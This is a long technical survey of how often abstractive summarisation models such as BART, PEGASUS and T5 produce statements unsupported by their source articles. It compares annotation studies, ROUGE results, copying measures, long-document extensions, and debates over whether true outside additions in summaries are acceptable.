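### The scores that made BART's name

In 2019, BART set records on both news datasets. Each cell gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

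| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 16.30 / 1.60 / 11.95 | 40.42 / 17.62 / 36.67 |
| Pointer-generator network with a guard against repetition | 28.10 / 8.02 / 21.72 | 39.53 / 17.28 / 36.38 |
| BERTSUMEXTABS, which starts from BERT | 38.81 / 16.50 / 31.27 | 42.13 / 19.60 / 39.18 |
| UniLM, another pretrained Transformer | – | 43.33 / 20.21 / 40.51 |
| BART | 45.14 / 22.27 / 37.25 | 44.16 / 21.28 / 40.90 |
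| PEGASUS, pretrained on HugeNews | 47.21 / 24.56 / 39.25 | 44.17 / 21.47 / 41.11 |

On XSum, BART beat the best earlier system by about six points on every ROUGE measure. On CNN/DailyMail, it beat UniLM by about one point or less, and its ROUGE-1 score was only 3.7 points higher than the score from copying the article's first three sentences. Within months, PEGASUS overtook BART on XSum and matched it on CNN/DailyMail.

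A model scores better on ROUGE, as on perplexity, when it correctly guesses details that are in XSum's reference summaries but not in the articles. The scores therefore do not show how much of the six-point gain came from better summarising and how much from better guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also gave crowd workers the article and asked them to rate summaries of it from 1 to 5. On XSum, PEGASUS and the human-written references both averaged 3.0. On CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS averaged 3.6 and the references 3.1. These were overall ratings, so a fluent summary with a wrong detail could still score well.

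### The training summaries set the style

*Newsroom* introduced two measures of how much a summary copies. A program moves through the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest sequence starting there that also occurs in the article. If it finds one, it records the sequence as a fragment and jumps to the end of it. Otherwise it counts the word as new. If |f| is the number of words in a fragment f, and |S| the number in the summary, then

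coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. In the example from *Newsroom*, a ten-word summary contains one fragment of three words and one of four. Its coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the same seven words came from seven different places in the article, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7. A summary consisting of one copied ten-word sentence has a coverage of 1 and a density of 10.

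A summary with high coverage can still be unfaithful. Every word of "Algae eat the corals" appears in the article about fish, so its coverage is 1, but its density is only 1.5 and the claim is false.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, measured something close to coverage, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article. They used 50 articles from each dataset and ran each model on both:

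| | Overlap, XSum articles | Overlap, CNN/DailyMail articles | ROUGE-1, XSum | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 97% | 97% | 20.3 | 39.3 |
| PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum | 68% | 75% | 48.3 | 19.7 |
| Reference summaries | 61% | 83% | – | – |

Each model kept the style of its own training summaries when given the other dataset's articles, and its ROUGE score fell sharply. The two models are different networks, so fine-tuning data may not explain the whole difference. But BART fine-tuned on XSum also rephrases heavily. Lewis and colleagues noted that few phrases in its summaries came from the input.

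The loss explains how the same pretrained weights can learn to copy more on one dataset than on another. CNN/DailyMail's references reuse much more of the article's wording than XSum's do. When the decoder has just written a phrase from the article, continuing with the article's next word is often correct on CNN/DailyMail, so training makes copying more likely. On XSum the article's next word is usually wrong, as "eat" was in the example above, so training lowers its probability. The decoder then has to rely more on the general sense of the article and on associations from pretraining, which is one cause of hallucination.

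BART copied even more than the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries did (97% against 83%). One likely reason is that writers can depart from an article's wording in many ways but can continue copying it in only one. Each departure is therefore fairly improbable, so beam search favours copying.

The same shift appears in the names BART uses. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (2022) reports the percentage of named entities (people, places, organisations and the like) in a summary that also appear in the source. It was 92.6% for BART without fine-tuning in one test, and 54.1% for BART fine-tuned on XSum. PEGASUS also copies before fine-tuning. *ARMAN* (2021), which adapts the PEGASUS method to Persian, attributes this to the selected sentences that Zhang and colleagues left in the input during pretraining, since the model could copy them into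 its output.

Rules that reward or penalise copying during decoding can change how much a trained model rephrases its source. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) used such rules to make a model trained on XSum and one trained on CNN/DailyMail rephrase to a similar degree. The XSum model was still considerably less faithful, so its errors do not come from rephrasing alone.

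### Documents that do not fit

BART accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and programs normally cut off the rest of a longer document. This limit is enough for most news stories. The books used in *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) average 139,219 tokens, so the limit covers less than 1% of a book of that length.

BART's input is limited to 1,024 tokens for two reasons. BART learned a separate list of numbers for each position in the input, and it has none for position 1,025. Self-attention also takes a lot of computation and memory, because it compares every token with every other. Phang, Zhao and Liu (2022), in *Investigating Efficiently Extending Transformers for Long Input Summarization*, calculate that lengthening the input from 512 tokens to 16,384, a factor of 32, multiplies the memory for the encoder's self-attention by 32², or 1,024.

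*Longformer* (2020) introduced LED, a version of BART that accepts 16,384 tokens. To reach that length, its developers joined 16 copies of BART's 1,024 position embeddings end to end. In the encoder, each token attends only to a window of 1,024 tokens around it, except for the first token, which exchanges information with the whole document. The encoder's computation therefore grows in proportion to the document's length. The decoder still attends to the whole document and to the summary generated so far. On scientific papers, with the abstracts as reference summaries, LED's ROUGE-1 score rose from 44.4 when it was given 4,096 tokens of each paper to 46.6 when it was given 16,384.

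Phang and colleagues extended PEGASUS to the same length and called the result PEGASUS-X. They divided the input into blocks and let tokens attend only within their own block. To carry information between blocks, they shifted the blocks by half their length in every other layer and added global tokens connected to the whole input. In a smaller test model, the shift raised ROUGE-1 on scientific papers from 46.7 to 47.7. They also gave PEGASUS-X extra pretraining on long documents. Full self-attention remained better for short articles, scoring 40.0 on XSum against 38.7 for blocks with global tokens.

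Other methods keep the original encoder and run it on one piece of the document at a time. *CoPERLex* (2025), a paper on summarising legal cases, describes two. SLED encodes overlapping chunks and lets the decoder attend to all of them together. Unlimiformer stores the encoded tokens in a searchable index, and each decoder layer retrieves only the most relevant ones, so the input can be any length.

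*PRIMERA* (Xiao, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model of the same name that summarises several documents at once, which can cause additional errors when the sources get mixed up. The model starts from LED and joins the documents into one input of up to 4,096 tokens, with a marker between them. Xiao and colleagues pretrained it on groups of news articles about the same event, using a variant of PEGASUS's missing-sentence task. PEGASUS's rule for choosing which sentences to remove works poorly here because it favours repetition. In three articles about wildfires in Colorado, it picked a fire officer's warning that two of them quoted word for word. PRIMERA's rule starts from the names that occur in the most documents, such as "Colorado", and for each name picks the sentence containing it that overlaps most with the other documents. In the same articles, it picked a sentence about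 a closed forest and the evacuation of more than 2,000 homes.

Without fine-tuning, PRIMERA scored a ROUGE-1 of 42.0 on Multi-News, a dataset of grouped news articles, compared with 32.0 for PEGASUS, 27.3 for BART and 17.3 for LED. Zhang and colleagues had reported 36.5 for PEGASUS. On WCEP, a dataset with much shorter reference summaries, PEGASUS beat PRIMERA by 33.2 to 28.0. LED's low score on Multi-News suggests that a longer input helps little until further training teaches the model to use it.

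## How often do the summaries say things the source does not support?

ROUGE does not use the source document, so researchers measure how often summaries are unfaithful by asking people to check them against the articles. Annotators find errors in about two-thirds of BART's summaries on XSum and about a quarter on CNN/DailyMail. The often-quoted figure of "over 70%" comes from older systems.

### The first large count

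Maynez and colleagues drew their 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each: the reference summary and the output of four systems. Two of the systems were the pointer-generator network and a convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues had designed for XSum. The other two, TRANS2S and BERTS2S, were both Transformers with 12 layers and a hidden size of 768. TRANS2S started from random parameters, and BERTS2S started from BERT's. Maynez and colleagues left out the fine-tuned GPT model that wrote "Zac Goldwin" because its ROUGE scores were poor.

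Three annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. All were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot rounds. They highlighted every span that the article did not support, labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic, and ignored all other aspects of quality. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word:

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
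| Pointer-generator network | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TRANS2S (no pretraining) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BERTS2S (pretrained) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Reference summaries | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' own sentences, which add details missing from the articles, were no better supported by them than the systems' summaries were. Some also contain intrinsic hallucinations. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has added the connection from memory. But the systems made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists, so imitating the journalists' sentences does not explain all of the systems' errors.

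Pretraining helped a little. The pretrained BERTS2S hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, compared with 79.3% for TRANS2S, but with 500 summaries per system, each rate has a margin of error of almost four percentage points. For extrinsic hallucinations alone, the difference was not statistically significant. The unsupported spans in BERTS2S's summaries were also shorter, averaging 6.1 words, compared with 7.4 for TRANS2S and 8.5 for the pointer-generator network.

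The test did not include BART, PEGASUS or T5. The paper came out several months after BART, but the four systems it tested are older. Its conclusion that more than 70% of one-sentence summaries contain hallucinations applies to those systems on XSum and does not provide a rate for BART.

### Seven types of error

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) recorded the kinds of error in summaries from both news datasets. The FRANK collection has 2,250 annotated summaries. Five systems, including BART, generated 1,250 of them from 250 CNN/DailyMail articles, and the four systems that Maynez and colleagues had tested generated the other 1,000 from 250 XSum articles.

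Three crowd workers judged each sentence. They first decided whether the article supported it and, if not, chose one or more types of error. To qualify, workers had to score at least 85% on a test. During the work, the program added falsified sentences to some summaries and blocked workers who missed too many.

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrated the types with a short passage about vaccines. In the passage, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, but scientists do not expect it to be ready that year. Five of the seven types concern a single statement:

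| Type | What is wrong | Example | BART on CNN/DailyMail | BERTS2S on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." | 4% | 10% |
| Entity | Who or what was involved | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." | 25% | 25% |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." | 8% | 23% |
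| Out of article | The information is not in the source | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." | 17% | 38% |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." | 17% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of each system's faulty summaries, and one summary can contain several types of error. The remaining two types, coreference errors and discourse link errors, mostly arise between sentences.

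Out-of-article errors correspond to extrinsic hallucinations, while predicate, entity and circumstance errors are mostly intrinsic. The boundary is unclear in practice. When two workers agreed on a predicate or circumstance error, a third who disagreed often chose "out of article".

How far did the workers agree that a sentence was unfaithful in the first place? On average, 91% of them sided with the majority. That sounds high, but with three workers and two options the figure cannot fall below 67%. An average of 91% means that all three agreed on about 73% of sentences, and that any two workers agreed about 82% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for luck:

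κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between two annotators and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Pagnoni and colleagues reported a κ of 0.58, which implies a chance rate of about 57%, since (0.82 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.58. For the type of error, κ was only 0.39. The annotators of Maynez and colleagues, who labelled individual words, reached between 0.67 and 0.73. The majority verdict in FRANK was still fairly reliable. In a small check against an expert's labels, a similar measure of agreement came to 0.86.

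Pagnoni and colleagues counted a sentence as faulty if most annotators found an error in it, and a summary as faulty if it had at least one such sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, BART had the lowest rate of faulty summaries of the five systems, at 23.8%, compared with 74.8% for an older sequence-to-sequence network. The body of the paper gives 27% for BART and 23% for BERTSum, a system that starts from BERT, but the detailed table in the appendix has them the other way round, so the figures in the body are probably swapped.

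On XSum, even the best system, BERTS2S, had an error rate of 83.7%. The pointer-generator network's error rate was 26.5% on CNN/DailyMail, where it could copy long passages, and 96.9% on XSum. BART was not among the systems tested on XSum.

### BART, PEGASUS and T5

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, took 150 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail and had two experienced annotators mark the errors in the 600 summaries that BART and PEGASUS produced from them. The annotators met after every 50 items to settle disagreements, which were common (κ was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail).

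Their definition of an error was more lenient than that of Maynez and colleagues. If a detail was missing from the article but Wikipedia confirmed it, they counted it as world knowledge rather than an error. For example, one of BART's summaries mentions "Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The article did not give the first name "Wayne", but it was correct, so it counted as world knowledge. "Manchester City" counted as an extrinsic error. Even under this rule, 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error.

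Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, used the same annotations to report the share of summaries with an error of either kind. They also had T5's summaries of 100 articles from each dataset annotated:

| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 66.7% | 24.7% |
| PEGASUS | 60.7% | 13.3% |
| T5 | 82.0% | 26.7% |

On XSum, 100 of BART's 150 summaries and 91 of PEGASUS's were faulty, a difference that could easily be chance. On CNN/DailyMail the counts were 37 and 20, a difference harder to attribute to chance. T5 may not really be the least faithful of the three, because different annotators judged its summaries using FRANK's error types, which count a detail missing from the source as an error even if Wikipedia confirms it.

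The table gives error rates per summary, but the gap between the datasets is larger per sentence, because a CNN/DailyMail summary has about three sentences and an XSum summary has one. If errors occurred independently, a rate of 24.7% per summary would mean that about 9% of BART's CNN/DailyMail sentences contained an error, since 1 − 0.91³ ≈ 0.25. A sentence from the XSum model would then be about seven times as likely to contain one.

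Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found a similar rate for BART on XSum. They asked seven crowd workers to judge summaries of 50 articles as correct or incorrect. On average, 37.4% of the verdicts on the standard BART model were "correct" and about 63% were "incorrect". Goyal and Durrett had told the workers that most of the summaries would be "at least mildly incorrect", which may have made them stricter. Some errors were obvious, however. For an article about Dilma Rousseff's departure from Brazil's presidential palace, one of the three versions of BART tested placed the palace in "the capital, brussels".

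Goyal and Durrett also annotated 100 of BART's XSum summaries themselves, classing 60% of the errors as extrinsic and 40% as intrinsic. These percentages do not show how many summaries contained errors. On 50 summaries that both annotated, they agreed 74% of the time on which spans were errors.

For CNN/DailyMail, studies disagree about whether intrinsic or extrinsic errors are more common. Goyal and Durrett examined summaries by ten mostly older systems and found errors in 14%, most of them intrinsic. These errors typically arose when a system shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Wu and colleagues' annotators found an average of 30 errors in T5's 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries, and almost none involved information from outside the article. Cao and Wang,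 however, found that extrinsic errors dominated on both datasets. The studies covered different systems, and their annotators probably also differed on what counts as intrinsic, as the disagreements in FRANK suggest. The overall error rates are therefore more trustworthy than the split between the two kinds.

### Counting names

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, provide a more direct comparison of the two fine-tuning datasets, because they gave every model the same articles. They were studying gender and racial bias, so they took 683 reports from the *Wall Street Journal* and the Chinese news agency Xinhua and made up to 20 versions of each with different personal names. Software then picked out the names of people in each summary and looked for them in the article. These are the shares of names that it could not find, with ranges across four sets of altered articles:

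| | Fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | Fine-tuned on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.0–4.7% | 46–51% |
| PEGASUS | 3.3–4.4% | 32–41% |

The same pretrained network was about ten times as likely to produce an unsupported name after fine-tuning on XSum. The exact percentages deserve some caution:

- Altering the names may have caused extra errors, because the models sometimes restored a person's real name from memory.
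- The same mistake could recur in many versions of one article. In 13,660 summaries, the XSum version of BART named Farai Sevenzo, a journalist who has written for the BBC, 352 times without any basis in the article.
- The software made mistakes. When Steen and Markert checked 40 flagged names by hand, 13 were false alarms. In one type of case, the software failed to connect "Bush" with "the Bush administration".

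None of these problems is likely to explain a tenfold difference. The XSum figure also fits the earlier result from *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, which implies that about 46% of named entities were unsupported.

Rates per name and per summary can give very different impressions. In one of the four sets, BART's XSum-style summaries contained an average of only 0.27 names, and 51% of those were unsupported, or about one unsupported name for every seven summaries. Its CNN/DailyMail-style summaries averaged 0.97 names, of which 4.7% were unsupported, or about one for every 22 summaries. The XSum model's rate was therefore about 11 times higher per name but only about three times higher per summary.

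### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Counting wrong names or other entities also misses some errors. "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" is false, though its names and date are correct. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) separately labels every entity in 800 of BART's XSum summaries, partly to find out which unsupported ones are true. It notes that Maynez and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, often highlighted a whole summary if it failed to capture the document's meaning.

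The rule for combining annotators' verdicts matters as well. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to mark the same word, while Pagnoni and colleagues needed only a majority to find fault with the sentence. For XSum, Pagnoni and colleagues reused the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had collected, so the two sets of results are for the same systems' output:

| | Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues |
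|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Pointer-generator network | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 89.8% |
| TRANS2S | 79.3% | 96.9% |

To estimate how much the rule could contribute, suppose each annotator has an independent 80% chance of noticing a particular error. All three will notice it 0.8³ = 51% of the time, but at least two will notice it 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of the time. Real annotators tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the actual effect is smaller. The results also differ because Pagnoni and colleagues used crowd workers and counted garbled grammar as an error. BERTS2S came first in both studies, but the pointer-generator network fell from second place to joint last.

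The same annotations can produce different hallucination rates. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of programs that detect unfaithful text, reuses the annotations of Maynez and colleagues but labels each summary by majority vote.

Rates also vary with the kind of document. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) tested several versions of BART and PEGASUS on long documents. The lowest share of summaries with errors was 21% for scientific papers and 60% for government reports, in both cases from a form of PEGASUS. Human judges rated PEGASUS considerably more faithful than BART, even though the two had similar ROUGE scores.

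In FRANK, 92% of summaries on XSum and 43% on CNN/DailyMail contained an error. The overall rate was 60%, which Wu and colleagues mistakenly cite as the rate on XSum.

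## Are unsupported statements sometimes true, and are they then acceptable?

Many of the details that BART adds to its summaries are true. One BBC article about asylum seekers refers to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct, although the article gives neither his title nor his first name. Cao, Dong and Cheung use this example in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* to argue that some hallucinations help the reader.

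To find out how common such additions are, two of the researchers and three graduate students checked the 2,838 entities (such as names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 of BART's XSum summaries. They looked for each entity's support in the article first, then searched online if there was none. If they found nothing to confirm or refute an entity, they labelled it as not true. Their agreement was high (κ = 0.81).

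| | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.69% | "Edinburgh Zoo", in a report on a panda there |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.54% | "Cardiff", for an article that mentions only Marl Park |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.83% | "the Waverley cafe" as the site of a siege in Sydney, which took place at the Lindt café |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.94% | "Swansea" as the site of a collapsed power station, when it was a victim's home town |

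About 51% of the extrinsic additions were true. The paper concludes that more than half of all hallucinated entities are true, but the share is 48% counting the 55 intrinsic errors as well.

### Why an earlier study found so few

Maynez and colleagues had reported that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. In their detailed results, the figure was about 94% for the four systems together and 90% for BERTS2S, the pretrained one. Even so, the share of true additions is about five times as high in the later study.

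Annotators in both studies could search the web and needed positive evidence before calling something true, so the treatment of unverifiable details does not explain the gap.

The unit of counting explains part of it. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail outweighed any number of true ones. The summary with the correct year "2016" and the non-existent "Zac Goldwin" would count as false. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. BART's 800 summaries contain 1.08 extrinsic additions each on average, of which 0.53 were not shown to be true. If additions are scattered at random (a Poisson distribution) and each is true or false independently of the others, the share of affected summaries with only true additions is

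(e^−0.53 − e^−1.08) / (1 − e^−1.08) ≈ 0.38

Counting by summary would thus lower the share from 51% to about 38%, still far above 10%. Errors outside the entities, such as a wrong verb, would lower it further, because Maynez and colleagues required everything in the summary to be true.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models. Maynez and colleagues found that 10% of BERTS2S's summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were true, compared with 3% to 7% for the three systems without pretraining. BART trained on far more text than BERT did, so its unsupported statements may be true more often. Nobody has judged both models' summaries under one set of rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

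### Telling true additions from false ones

Cao, Dong and Cheung noticed that BART tends to give false additions a low probability, and they built a classifier, EntFA, on that basis. It uses two probabilities for each entity. Let e₁ to eₖ be the entity's tokens, c the rest of the summary and x the article:

prior(e) = Πₜ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c)

posterior(e) = Πₜ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c, x)

The prior comes from the pretrained BART, which fills the gap in the summary without seeing the article. The posterior comes from a second copy of BART, which Cao, Dong and Cheung trained to restore a masked entity in an XSum reference summary given the article. A third feature is whether the entity appears in the article. To classify a new entity, the program finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar features and assigns the majority label.

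In this example the probabilities and neighbours are invented:

| | Prior | Posterior | In the article? | Labels of the 20 nearest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cardiff" (one token) | 0.04 | 0.63 | No | 16 true, 4 false | True |
| "Waverley" (two tokens) | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | No | 3 true, 17 false | False |

The article on the chameleon found in Marl Park quotes RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity, which makes "Cardiff" much more likely. Nothing in the article on the Sydney siege points to "Waverley". The real averages show the same pattern, with a mean posterior of 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

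Cao, Dong and Cheung compared EntFA with two simpler rules on the 30% of the data they set aside for testing. The first, word overlap, treats every entity missing from the article as both unsupported and false. The second does so only if the entity's prior is also higher than its posterior.

| Accuracy | Is it unsupported? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.93% | 81.25% |
| Missing, and prior above posterior | 74.18% | 84.54% |
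| EntFA | 93.09% | 90.95% |

The results in the second column are less impressive when compared with a program that calls every entity true. About 85% of the labelled entities are true, so this program would match or beat both of the simpler rules. EntFA reduces the error rate from about 15% to 9%. In a harder test with three labels (supported, true addition, false addition), it recognised only 56% of the false additions, and only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions were correct. EntFA relies mostly on the posterior. Removing it lowers the F1 score for truth from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the prior lowers the score by less than two points.

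EntFA does not check entities against an external source. A high posterior means that a BBC journalist would probably have written that entity for such an article. This is good evidence that the entity is true only while the world resembles the training data.

### Where BART learned the true additions

BART could have learned Juncker's title in pretraining or from the XSum training set. To find out which, Cao, Dong and Cheung trained another gap-filling copy of BART on CNN/DailyMail instead of XSum. Both copies had the same pretraining, but many true additions had a high posterior probability under the XSum copy and a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail copy.

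That alone could mean the CNN/DailyMail copy had learned to prefer words from the article. So for every true addition, they looked up the ten most similar training articles in each dataset. Where the XSum copy strongly favoured the added entity (by a factor of about 150 or more, if their logarithms are natural), the entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the similar XSum examples and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail ones. Where the XSum copy had no advantage, the averages were 2.85 and 2.46. Many true additions therefore seem to come from fine-tuning, although the counts don't rule out that pretraining supplied some too.

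Training on the same dataset, XSum, can also lead models to add false information. In one experiment, BART was trained on 50,000 pairs of articles and reference summaries. When pairs whose summaries mention only entities from the article were replaced with pairs whose summaries include outside entities, BART's ROUGE score rose, but EntFA judged a smaller share of the entities in its output to be true.

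### Rewarding true additions

Cao, Dong and Cheung also used EntFA to train a summariser. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every word of a reference summary as equally worth imitating. They instead gave each token a reward rₜ. If the token belonged to an entity that EntFA classed as false, the reward was −2 or −4. Otherwise it was the probability that an ordinarily fine-tuned BART gave the token. Training then followed the gradient

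∇J = E [ Σₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) Qₜ ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ], where Qₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Tokens with a large Qₜ become more probable, while tokens that belong to or lead up to a penalised entity gain less probability or lose some.

Most of the penalised entities were probably true, because BBC journalists wrote the reference summaries. EntFA flagged them because the article gave little reason to expect them. The penalty therefore trains the model not to add details it would have to guess, which is useful even when the label "false" is wrong.

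| | ROUGE-1 | Entities absent from the article | Score from DAE, a separate faithfulness detector | Entities that EntFA judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.1 | 42.0% | 34.6 | 82.8% |
| Penalty of 2 | 44.6 | 37.2% | 37.3 | 90.1% |
| Penalty of 4 | 43.0 | 32.8% | 40.8 | 92.5% |

The last column is weak evidence because EntFA also supplied the reward, and a model can learn to score well on EntFA without becoming more accurate. The scores in the two middle columns also improve and do not depend on EntFA, but they measure how close a summary is to the article, not whether it is true. Cao, Dong and Cheung did not have people check the new summaries.

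### Should a summary contain anything from outside?

Despite their finding, Maynez and colleagues accept outside material in principle if it is true and improves the summary, just as a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, add that human writers do this constantly. In XSum, 59.9% of the places named in the reference summaries are missing from the articles. In Wikidata, a public database of facts, 31.6% of those missing places are one link away from something in the article. One article describes a fire at a firm called Plasgran in Wimblington. T5's summary put the fire in Oxfordshire, while the journalist's summary put it in Cambridgeshire, which is where Wikidata places Wimblington. A system that adds "Cambridgeshire" from Wikidata can show where the fact came from, whereas BART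 cannot do that for Juncker's title.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) raises the related objection that checking summaries only against the source penalises human writers more than language models. People more often add outside material deliberately, as context, while models more often make it up.

The opposing view is that the source must support everything in a summary, which Liu and colleagues take as the normal rule. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps this strict definition but labels a hallucination "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome the addition. The paper applies its labels to 660 summaries by ten language models, selecting summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate when only unwanted hallucinations counted (49%), but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones counted as well (84%),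 so the choice of rule can change how models rank. The annotators agreed fairly well on clear cases but poorly on which additions were benign.

A reader who has only the summary can't easily apply the permissive rule. Someone who doesn't know who Juncker is gains most from the added title and is also least able to notice if it is wrong. An extrinsic entity in a BART summary is about as likely to be false or unverifiable as true, and nothing in the sentence marks it as an addition. Having the article doesn't help much, because it doesn't mention the added fact. The strict rule is the better default for BART. It excludes some useful context, but anyone with the article can check whether a summary follows it. The case for additions is stronger when a system can cite a source for each one.

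### When the facts change

A model can also add a statement that was true when its training data was written but has since become false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, gave PEGASUS a 2021 CNN article about "President Joe Biden", and its summary began with "Vice President Joe Biden". For a 2020 BBC article that named Boris Johnson and described the prime minister's lockdown, PEGASUS wrote that "Prime Minister David Cameron" had defended the response to the coronavirus. Cameron had left office in 2016, but the XSum training articles run from 2010 to 2017 and often pair his name with the title.

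To measure the problem, Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata to find political posts that had changed hands after 2019, and collected articles from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned both the post and the person. They annotated summaries of 150 such articles from each broadcaster:

| PEGASUS, articles from 2020 to 2022 | Any hallucination | Outdated information |
|---|---|---|
| BBC (fine-tuned on XSum) | 61.1% | 39.8% |
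| CNN (fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail) | 10.2% | 3.9% |

These rates apply to articles chosen to provoke the error, which would be less common in summaries of ordinary news. The percentages also correspond to totals of 108 and 127 articles rather than 150. Those totals match the shares on which the two annotators agreed, so the percentages probably leave out disputed cases.

A Transformer without pretraining produced outdated information in 33.3% of the BBC summaries. Cheang and colleagues conclude that pretraining encourages such errors, but the difference between this Transformer and PEGASUS is only about seven summaries and could be chance. The difference between the two fine-tuning datasets is much larger. CLIFF, a training method that teaches a model to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, cut the share of summaries with outdated information to 25.0% on BBC articles but raised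 it slightly on CNN articles, to 6.3%.

Biden's old title is unacceptable under either rule, because the article contradicts it. Juncker's title is harder to judge. He left the Commission in 2019, so adding the title would be wrong if the article were from 2021 and mentioned only "Mr Juncker", but the article might not reveal the error. EntFA would probably accept the title, since its probabilities come from older news. A database carries the opposite risk, because it may be newer than the article. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Biden as president when they used it, although the articles in their datasets were written before he took office. Under the permissive rule, a checker therefore needs the date of the article as well as the fact.

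Newer training data does not fully solve this. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that language models often name a former office-holder even when they can produce the current one under other conditions. Older documents are also a problem. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on superseded medical guidelines as on current ones. Both papers tested question answering, but a model that adds background to a summary relies on the same knowledge learned in training.

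### Medicine and law

Summaries of patients' records need the strict rule. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a summary that includes "leg ultrasound negative" when the record mentions no such result. General medical knowledge can't confirm a finding about one patient, and a doctor might cancel a scan because of the unsupported result. *AgenticSum* (2026), which tests a system for clinical notes, counts every statement without explicit support in the note as a hallucination.

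The strict rule works badly for summaries that explain medical research to the public. *PlainQAFact* (2025) found that 44% of the sentences in such summaries add explanation, such as definitions and background, and that 66% of these cannot be directly confirmed from the scientific abstract. Banning the unconfirmed sentences would remove over a quarter of all sentences, including much of what makes the summaries readable. But the additions are risky when a model writes them. In *FactPICO* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote simpler summaries of medical trials than Alpaca, a weaker model, but also added more false information.

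*ReLay* (2026) automatically splits a summary into claims and uses a language model to check them. It checks claims that restate the abstract against the abstract, and added explanations against research papers retrieved from the medical database PubMed. On 77 claims, the model's judgements matched those of the majority of three medical annotators 90.9% of the time.

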